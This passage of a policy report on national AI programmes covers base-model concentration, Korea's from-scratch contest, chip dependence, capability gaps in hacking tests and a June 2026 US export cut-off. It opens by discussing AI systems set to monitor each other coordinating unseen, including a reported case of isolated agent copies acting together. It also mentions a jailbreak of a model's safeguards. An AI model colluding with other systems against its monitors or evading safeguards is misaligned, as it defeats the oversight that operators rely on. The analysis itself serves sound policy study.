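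The ability to match without communicating could be a problem if a state uses one AI system to supervise another, or relies on two systems to report each other's misconduct. If each can anticipate the other's choices, they may be able to coordinate in ways their operators did not intend. Ezaki and colleagues cite research by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who found that groups of interacting language models settle on shared conventions without anyone directing them. Those were experiments, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated copies of OpenAI agents had acted together.

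Copies of one company's agents are more likely to behave this way than systems that rival governments run with opposing instructions. In Payne's experiments, copies of the same model fought each other when their instructions put them in conflict. A state that relies on several AI systems to watch one another should therefore test them together as well as separately, and include copies of the same model in those tests.

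## Surveys of national AI programmes: whose models, chips and data

The experiments mostly tested models that companies had built for their own customers. Whether national systems would fail together as often depends on what governments build them from. The fullest public record of national AI projects is the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS launched in April 2026 and updated in August. It covers 184 projects in 67 countries. About 59% are for infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, 32% for models and 9% for data.

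CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it has a documented government commitment, material support such as money or computing time, and a stated aim of treating AI as a national strategic asset. If the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to infrastructure or $250,000 to a model or dataset. CNAS set these minimums low to avoid excluding poorer countries.

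The CNAS index leaves out some things that matter for whether national AI can restrain anyone. It does not cover the United States or China. It also excludes governments that simply buy access to a commercial model, so it understates how many states rely on AI that a supplier could suddenly cut off. Because CNAS works from public documents, it probably misses secret military systems, which might matter most in a confrontation. However, the index does include projects that governments have only announced, some of which may never materialise.

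The effort is also more concentrated than the total of 67 countries suggests. According to CNAS, 40% of the countries back just one project, while ten countries account for nearly 40% of all projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for almost two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, although that figure includes both money spent and money promised. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes for all three of computing power, models and data.

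### Which models governments build on

Governments often don't say where their models come from. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the main page of CNAS's index, identifies the base model for only 25 of about 63 model projects. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25, and three-fifths of all the foreign base models are American. CNAS counts another 21 projects that train a model from scratch, which is a third of the total, although it elsewhere puts the share at about 40%. The starting point of at least 17 projects is therefore unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether those models share a base with others.

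Chavez, who helped write the index, gave more detailed counts from January 2026 in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026). At that time 23 projects disclosed a base model, and some had more than one, making 36 uses. Llama accounted for 14, the French company Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper for 3. Chavez did not name the base model for the remaining use.

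To measure how concentrated these choices are, one can work out how many equally popular base models would be just as concentrated. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of each base, the answer is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

For the January counts, this is 36² / (14² + 7² + 6² + 5² + 3² + 1²), or 1,296/316, which is about 4.1. It equals the effective number of independent systems if models with the same base make identical errors and models with different bases err independently. By the August update, Gemma was used as often as Mistral, and Egypt had started using Qwen. Adding one use each for Gemma and Qwen raises the result only to about 4.2.

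The choices look more concentrated when grouped by the country that could restrict future releases. American companies made the base model in at least 23 of the 36 cases, France's Mistral in 7 and China's Alibaba in 5. By the same formula, this is about as concentrated as an even split between two countries.

Both assumptions behind the figure of 4.1 are too simple, because retraining makes derivatives of one base differ and models from separate families still share errors. Using one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. At those correlations, 36 systems spread across the base models in the January proportions would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. If all 36 came from different families, they would still be equivalent to only 3.6.

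Persuading governments to choose more varied base models might therefore achieve surprisingly little. It would achieve more if models built on the same base are much more alike than other models of the same family. They may be, judging by the two closely related Llama models that Kim and colleagues compared.

Models trained from scratch could add more variety. Chavez counted 17 projects that used only this method. If each counts as its own family and the other 23 projects are divided among the bases in the same proportions as before, the 40 projects have an effective number of about 11. This figure rests on the optimistic assumption that separately trained models make unrelated mistakes.

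The supply of open models may also shrink. Chavez reports that Meta judged its newer model, Muse Spark, unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. Governments with Llama-based projects might then have to find another supplier for their next version or keep building on older Llama models.

More of these projects now use Chinese models. Before 2025, only one, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Qwen. Projects in six countries now use Chinese models: Qwen in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, and a model from 01.AI in Kazakhstan. The Emirati case shows that a country's alliances say little about which models it builds on. K2-Think, a reasoning model from a university and a technology company in Abu Dhabi, was built on Qwen and released in September 2025, a few months after the Emirates announced a large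 data-centre project with OpenAI.

Even the United States depends on foreign models to some extent. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists their examples, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

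### South Korea's test of independence

South Korea has gone further than most countries in trying to define what makes a model its own. According to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, the government announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. Teams of companies would compete for state support over several rounds. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* explains that officials wanted protection in case an American or Chinese company suddenly raised its prices or revoked a licence. The rules required teams to design and train a model from scratch and excluded derivatives of foreign models.

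In January 2026 critics compared a model from one of the five teams, led by the internet company Naver's cloud business, with Alibaba's Qwen and found that the weights of their vision encoders were very similar. A vision encoder turns images into signals that a language model can process. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* put the encoder at about 12% of the model's parameters. Naver admitted using the Chinese encoder but compared it to an optic nerve rather than the brain, and said it could switch to one of its own.

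The science ministry disqualified Naver on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that teams could use open-source tools, but had to start from newly initialised weights, train them themselves, and produce a model free of outside licensing constraints. The ministry accepted that Naver's borrowed encoders raised no licensing problem, so Naver failed only on the origin of the weights.

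The vice minister responsible for the project said that Naver had used the encoder's weights unchanged, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). This seems to conflict with Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), which describes how the company trained the encoder further to recognise Korean landmarks and read Korean script. In both accounts, Naver started with an encoder that had already been trained.

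The borrowed encoder was a modest risk for a state that wants to resist foreign pressure, because Alibaba could not switch it off. The greater danger was that the Korean model could share Qwen's weaknesses. An attacker who found an image that Qwen misread could try it on the Korean model too, although the extra training might have corrected some of these errors. A ministry that cares about both dangers has good reason to examine the weights as well as the licence.

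Copying a model's architecture is a weaker link than copying its weights. Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture accounts for only a little of the agreement between models. An unnamed industry source told The Asia Business Daily, in *Reference Allowed"... Government Proposes a Compromise*, that all five teams appeared to have started from Chinese architectures. The government settled on a compromise that let teams draw on open models if they proved they could develop and train a model themselves.

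Naver had its own replacement for the borrowed vision encoder within about five months of its disqualification. *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (Naver, 2026) describes the new encoder, which the company trained from random weights on Korean and English images and text. Naver built it into a model with 4 billion parameters and promoted that model for military use, including on networks with no outside connection. The new model is an eighth of the size of the one in the contest, but the episode suggests that a capable company can replace a borrowed part in months once it has a reason to.

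By August 2026 three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government would support them with Nvidia's B200 chips. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, reported about 1,000 chips and a leasing budget of about 40 billion won per team. The ministry had expelled a competitor over a Chinese component that nobody could withdraw, but the chips it offered the remaining teams were American, and Washington could restrict future supplies. Officials had little choice, as Korean companies don't yet offer a chip that could replace Nvidia's for training at this scale.

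### Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Switzerland

The Saudi government's AI company, HUMAIN, would have failed the Korean test. In September 2026 it announced humain-m3, an Arabic model based on the Chinese company MiniMax's MiniMax-M3, which had been available for only about three months. Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* reports that the model has 428 billion parameters and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of Arabic text.

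HUMAIN's September announcement, which GDN Online published, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". If MiniMax's engineers did most of the work, Saudi Arabia may be unable to fix a flaw or produce the next version without them, even if it holds the weights. HUMAIN also expected at the time to publish the weights in October under MiniMax's licence, so a Chinese company would set the terms for other users.

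A Chinese technology researcher saw the deal more favourably. He told the state-run *Global Times* that the Saudi side was getting infrastructure it could control, upgrade and adapt (Liu, 2026, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*). HUMAIN does seem to control the model, since it holds the weights. Whether it can upgrade the model depends on how much its staff learned from the project.

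Saudi Arabia, however, draws on more than one foreign supplier. Its older national model, ALLaM, is based on Llama, and Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) reports that the kingdom is also pursuing major American technology partnerships. With one American and one Chinese base, it could lose the next release of either and still have a model to develop further. The two models could also describe a political dispute between Washington and Beijing differently, if the leanings of their bases survive retraining.

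Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, is harder to assess. CNAS says 01.AI gave direct technical support and the model is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese base. If so, independent researchers cannot compare AlemLLM with its base to see which errors or political leanings it has inherited. Chatham House considers it much better for middle powers to rely on foreign open models than on proprietary ones, though still a form of dependence. If Kazakhstan has its own copy of the weights, it could keep AlemLLM running after a dispute with the supplier; otherwise, its position would be similar to renting a model.

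The base model Apertus and the translation tool that Ticino derived from it both come from Switzerland, so Swiss developers can trace an error in the tool back to the original training. Chavez points out that developers who train models from scratch and publish the weights also add to the open models that others can adapt. A government that distrusts both producer states could use such a model as its base, if the model is good enough for the task.

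These four countries made different choices about the model, and each choice trades speed against control. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for increasing a country's ability to make its own decisions, rather than as complete self-sufficiency. South Korea was willing to lose a strong competitor to protect that ability, while Saudi Arabia obtained a large Arabic model in a few months. The hardware that runs the model is a separate problem in both countries, as it is almost everywhere else.

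### Chips and clouds

Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. American companies are also involved in most of the projects at nearly every level, including servers and cloud services. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China becoming wholly independent of American technology in the near term. Models trained from scratch also depend on this technology. The Emirati government's Falcon was not built on a foreign model, but its developers trained a recent version on about 256 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, according to a table of national models in Lawfare.

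A country that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies is still exposed to American technology at another layer, as CNAS argues, but the move can give it much more time to respond to a cut-off. Two projects in the index illustrate the difference. Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, a $3.54 billion project for the emirate's government, has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and is provided and operated by the American company Oracle. Poland's Helios supercomputer also uses Nvidia processors, 440 of one type and 24 of another, but CNAS lists a Polish academic computing centre as its operator.

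If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving both governments, Oracle might have to withdraw from Abu Dhabi within days. The machines would still be in the emirate, but it would need people who could run them and software that worked without Oracle's support. The Polish centre could keep using its existing chips, but it would lose access to new chips, some spare parts and software updates, so its capacity would decline over years.

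The table gives rough estimates of how quickly each kind of dependence could stop a working system, assuming the supplier has no hidden way to disable equipment or software it has delivered.

| What the state relies on | Example | What the supplier could withhold | When the system would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rented model | ChatGPT through OpenAI for Countries | Access to the model | Within hours or days |
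| A cloud that a foreign company operates | Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud | Staff, management software and support | Within days or weeks, unless local staff can take over |
| Foreign chips in a locally run data centre | Poland's Helios | New chips, spare parts and updates | Over several years, as equipment fails |
| A copy of foreign weights | Taiwan's TAIDE | Later versions of the base model | It would keep running but become outdated |
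| A copy of foreign training data | Text collected from the web | Later collections | It would keep running |

A state that runs a copy of Llama on a foreign-run cloud can lose it within days. Moving that copy to a locally run data centre would protect the state far more than replacing Llama with a model trained from scratch in the same cloud, because its security is limited by whichever dependence can be cut off fastest. If the state is mainly worried about a shared flaw, though, moving the model won't help, and it would do better to use a different base model or different data.

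Governments seem to be concentrating on the danger of being cut off. Infrastructure made up 80% of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months. But these projects also make American chip exports more important to more countries. SemiAnalysis calls Nvidia the largest supporter of sovereign AI. This makes commercial sense, because several separate national data centres may buy more chips than one shared facility would. Nvidia therefore has a strong interest in continuing to supply them, but it would have to obey an American order to stop.

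Such an order would weaken many national programmes at once without disabling them immediately. Training a new model usually takes far more computing power than running an existing one, so the development of new models would suffer first. The threat would be most effective against states that hope to keep up with the most advanced models. A state that needs only translation or document searches could manage for years with the chips it already has.

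### Shared training data

Governments have put less effort into data than into any other layer, and much less than into chips. Only one in five of the governments that CNAS tracks backs a project with an explicit data component, and data projects made up 5% of new projects in the first half of 2026. Separately trained models make many of the same mistakes, and similar training text is one likely cause, so data is the layer that might do most to make national systems fail independently.

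Training from scratch does not by itself solve this problem. An Arab government funded Falcon, but its training data came mainly from English-language sources. SK Telecom trained A.X K1, an earlier entry in the Korean contest, on about 10 trillion tokens from the web, computer code, scientific material, books, Korean documents and synthetic (AI-generated) text. Korean material sets such a model apart from foreign rivals, but English web pages and public computer code are available to every developer.

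Even a country's own text may pass through foreign AI before a national model is trained on it, a process that Naver's technical report describes in unusual detail. Developers have a small model score each document's quality from 0 to 5, then discard those with low scores. Naver tried a scorer for English educational text on Korean documents, and the scorer often rejected useful ones unrelated to school subjects. Naver's Korean collection included game guides, consumer reviews and travel guides, which such a filter could easily score too low.

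So Naver trained a scorer for Korean. It fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples from its own collections, examples from FineWeb (a large public collection of filtered web pages), and poor documents that a language model had helped identify. In tests on Naver's own documents, the scorer classified 91% correctly, compared with 74% for the company's previous filter. This means a Chinese model was used to help select the Korean text that a candidate for South Korea's national AI would learn from. The ministry objected to the encoders in Naver's entry, not to this filter.

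A filter's influence is much harder to trace than a copied encoder's. Critics could find the encoder by comparing weights, but a filter leaves no weights in the finished model and affects only which documents are missing from the training data. If many developers start from similar filters, they may all discard the same unusual but valuable material, such as regional dialects or specialist records, and their models would share the same gaps.

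Synthetic text can spread errors more directly. Hidden traits seem to pass mainly between models with the same base, but any model can learn a plainly stated error from its training text. Naver used language models to rewrite documents, add reasoning steps to mathematical problems and describe charts, which helped make up for a shortage of good Korean text. Many smaller languages have the same shortage. But if ten governments asked the same leading model to write a million pages about history in their own languages, and it got a border dispute wrong, all ten national models could learn the error, even if each had a different base and ran on domestic hardware.

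No supplier can withdraw text that a country has already copied, so dependence on that text is safe in a trade dispute but hard to escape afterwards. A government cannot remove a flaw by cancelling a contract, and may have to find the text that caused it and retrain the model. Preventing such flaws probably takes less work than fixing them. National archives, court records and broadcasts contain material that foreign developers may not have, and Taiwan adapted its TAIDE model partly with government and local business data. Such data protects a group of states most if they also test whether their models make different mistakes.

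### Signs of greater independence

Some trends suggest less dependence on foreign partners and models. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the index's launch in April 2026 and its August update, and about half of the projects added since January had none. The number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year. Most are small, but a government that has trained one has staff who know how to do it again, and a government that only adapts or commissions models may not.

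A project can list only domestic partners and still depend on foreign technology, so the figures on foreign partners do not capture all such dependence. CNAS's entry for A.X K1 names only Korean companies and institutions as partners, but it also records that SK Telecom spent about 73 days training the model on as many as 1,536 Nvidia chips. The partners in a planned Spanish supercomputing centre for health AI are all Spanish or European, but its entry does not specify which chips the centre will use. A project at that stage may gain an American supplier when it orders its equipment.

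Chips that the US government does not control would give Korea more meaningful independence, and Korean companies are trying to provide them. The chip designer Rebellions is part of SK Telecom's team, and the ministry praised Upstage for working with another Korean designer, FuriosaAI. Neither partnership has yet replaced Nvidia's chips in the national contest.

China is further along, as Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on the Ascend chips it designs, although many leading Chinese models were still trained on American-designed hardware. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and software for running models on Chinese chips is spreading. For example, FlagRelease's *MiniMax-M3-hygon-FlagOS* packages MiniMax-M3, the base of the new Saudi model, to run on processors from the Chinese company Hygon.

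If that software can be adapted to humain-m3, Saudi Arabia could keep its model running even if it lost access to American chips. This would make an American cut-off less threatening, but the country would then depend on China for both the model and the hardware. A country that wants to resist pressure from both producer states would do better to ensure its model can run on either country's chips, and to keep enough of each in its own data centres.

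## Capability tests: how far national systems trail the leaders

A national model that no supplier can switch off is still a poor check if it is much weaker than the systems it has to restrain. Some of the best measurements of this gap come from tests of hacking, which states need both to attack others and to find holes in their own defences. The tests compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The best open model is roughly the upper limit for a government that adapts open weights.

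### The best open model against the closed leaders

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, but well behind the best closed American models. In one test, each model started with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. At the hardest level, they had to make that software run any code the attacker chose.

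| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Flaws exploited at the hardest level, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

A state with a weaker model can partly compensate by trying more often. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, nine attempts would produce at least one success 61% of the time, and twelve would do so 72% of the time. The best models succeed about that often in a single attempt. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and on a real network each failed attempt could alert the target. Repetition also helps little on tasks where the model almost never succeeds, such as the hardest level of the browser test.

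The gap looks smaller when measured in time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On general ability, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But a few months' delay matters most just after the leader has made a large advance. K3 could be only months behind and still do much worse because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in hacking that April.

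Open models have since reached that level. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched a leading closed model from June on three harder simulated networks. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, so AISI judged that the gap had broadly held.

Developers can also hold back particular abilities. Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's capacity for cyberattacks before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A government that adapts the model therefore starts with one less capable of cyberattacks than Moonshot could have released.

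Closed developers may similarly influence what others can copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's output, may explain K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. The public versions of the leading closed models have safeguards against requests to exploit such flaws, so they would provide few good examples to train on. If this explanation is right, states that rely on open models may be weakest in the areas the leaders guard most closely.

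### What this implies for national models

CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026. If so, the open models then available from France's Mistral, Switzerland's Apertus project and the Emirati Falcon team were all weaker and trailed the leading closed models by at least six months in general ability.

Adapting an existing model adds to the delay. HUMAIN announced its Saudi model about three months after MiniMax released the base model. The best open models trail the leaders by four to seven months, so even if MiniMax's model had matched them, the Saudi version would have started seven to ten months behind. On the same assumption, Taiwan's ten-month wait for a TAIDE update would put it 14 to 17 months behind.

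A weaker general model can be the better choice for a narrow job, as with Ticino's translation tool. But translation scores are weak evidence of a model's ability in hacking or scientific research, where a state would need to keep up with a great power.

It is harder to tell how far South Korea's models trail the leaders, because the teams in its national contest trained their own. The amount of computation they used gives some indication. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for chips of this kind, the training took at most about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 4% of 10²⁶, a threshold that some American laws use to identify frontier models.

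### From less computing power to a longer delay

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year. A state with little computing power can therefore match today's leading model eventually, once the amount needed falls to what the state has.

Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, and a state has a fraction s of the computing power that the leader used. After t years, an equally capable model needs only 1/aᵗ of the original amount. The state can afford it when 1/aᵗ equals s, which gives a wait of

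t = ln(1/s) / ln(a).

With 1% of the leader's computing power and a sixfold annual improvement, the wait is 4.61/1.79, or about 2.6 years. This result depends heavily on the estimated rate of improvement. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American AI safety institute, cites an older estimate of threefold a year. It argues that for developers catching up with an existing ability, the rate in 2023–2025 was more like 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

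| Annual fall in computing power needed | Wait with 10% of the leader's | Wait with 1% | Wait with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

These figures hold only if the state's computing power stays the same. If it doubled every year, the 2.6-year wait at 1% and a sixfold improvement would fall to about 1.9 years. Export limits on chips could prevent that growth.

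The delays AISI measured offer a rough test of the formula. At a sixfold rate, a delay of four to seven months implies that the Chinese developers had about 35% to 55% of the computing power behind the closed models they matched. At a 60-fold rate, they would have needed only 9% to 26%. If their actual share was well below a third, followers are catching up faster than they would at the sixfold rate.

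The formula also assumes that the state learns every new method as soon as the leader does. Any delay in learning them adds to the wait.

### When the leader speeds up and keeps its methods secret

Computing power may explain less of the gap than the formula suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

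That makes a competitive training run more feasible. If each of the roughly 1,000 Nvidia chips promised to a Korean team performs 900 trillion operations a second, the team would need about three and a half years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only four months for one of 10²⁵. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect said many of the company's 2026 models had used far less than 10²⁶ operations, so some frontier models could be close to the smaller figure.

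But a team also needs the methods, and discovering them takes additional computing power. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers use it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also model better algorithms as resulting partly from investment in computing power. A state that can pay for one large training run but not for thousands of experiments has to get most of its methods from others.

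METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated reason was that these confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

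If the leader speeds up and a follower cannot, the follower's delay grows. Suppose a state is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace. If the state continues at the leader's old pace, it will be 15 months behind two years later.

The cause of the speed-up affects whether other states can match it. If AI assistants are responsible, a government could rent or download similar ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. He uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to

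(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

AI assistants alone would not close the gap. Even if they gave a state as much research labour as the leader, with only 1% of the leader's research computing power it would progress on its own at about an eighth of the leader's speed.

The best followers have kept up so far. AISI found that the delay for open models broadly held steady between July and December, even as Anthropic's work was speeding up. That is evidence against a lead that compounds until no one can catch up, at least among released models. But these followers are Chinese companies that specialise in AI, and a national programme with fewer researchers and chips may not keep pace with them.

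### Models that nobody outside can test

The leaders' best models are not public. Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An internal model from November 2026 scores 186.3. According to 机器之心, another internal model had already scored 181.8 in September, so Anthropic had passed Fable 5.2's level about two months before the November model. Adding those two months to the four-to-seven-month lag for open models suggests that a government using the best open model could be six to nine months behind Anthropic's best internal models. This estimate is rough because the two gaps come from different tests.

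A December 2026 announcement illustrates why unreleased models matter. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing such models, each company had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptography that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They promptly reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

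Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), issued a warning on 2 December without naming the affected algorithms. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Other governments could not tell from these public notices how serious the problem was or which of their own systems it affected.

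A government that learns of such a weakness early can protect its own systems first, and could in principle use the weakness against others. There is no public evidence that the United States has done so. Two companies made the discovery, but both reported to the same government, so other countries did not gain an independent source of information.

Two companies found weaknesses independently, which also suggests a third could. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". A Chinese developer with a comparable model might make the same discovery and report it to Beijing. That would end an American monopoly on the knowledge, but countries without such a model would still have to wait for the American or Chinese government to tell them.

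### Which checks need an equal system

States need near parity when the first to find a flaw gains the advantage. A model nine months behind may eventually find the same flaw, but a rival could have used it by then. Parity would also matter greatly if a lead in AI could turn into a decisive strategic advantage.

Defence often requires much less capability. The new standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Any country can adopt them without a frontier model and without knowing which older algorithms are affected. The switch takes time, though. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. New encryption would also not protect messages already intercepted and stored, if the weaknesses make them readable.

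Finding holes in a country's own software is more demanding. AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A state that has only its national model does not get this time. For several months, an attacker with a frontier model could find flaws that the state's own system would miss. Renting a closed model for defence and keeping a national one in reserve would therefore protect the state better than using the national model alone, as long as the supplier keeps providing access.

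An auditor can be much weaker than the system it examines when the result can be checked objectively. A government can run a claimed attack on a test machine, or use a proof checker to verify a mathematical argument that none of its own models could have produced. A weak auditor is less reliable when the audit depends on a model's judgement, such as whether an intelligence assessment is sound. It may mark down correct answers that differ from its own, as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues.

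Access to the leading models can matter more to a country than the capability of its own. Britain's AISI helped measure the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. It had expert staff, purpose-built tests and more access than ordinary customers get. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to hosting independent evaluators who can test unreleased models with access similar to an employee's. For a middle power worried about what those models can do, having its own experts on such a team could be more useful than a national model that trails by a year.

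## Case study: the June 2026 cut-off of American models and the responses

In June 2026 every country that rented Anthropic's newest models lost them within hours. The company had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests to Fable 5 for hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed those they flagged to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

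At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to provide either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

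Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter granting permission did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic was still discussing with the government which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

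### The legal instrument

Export controls let the US government require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

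The law probably does not reach this far. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers but not its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. One of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but his order also applied to Canadians.

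The department could argue that access amounts to a transfer of technology, because a rival can train its own model on the American model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

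An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied with the order within hours, long before a court could have decided whether it was lawful, so a legal challenge is weak protection against this kind of cut-off.

### The security case and its critics

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, another official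 said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

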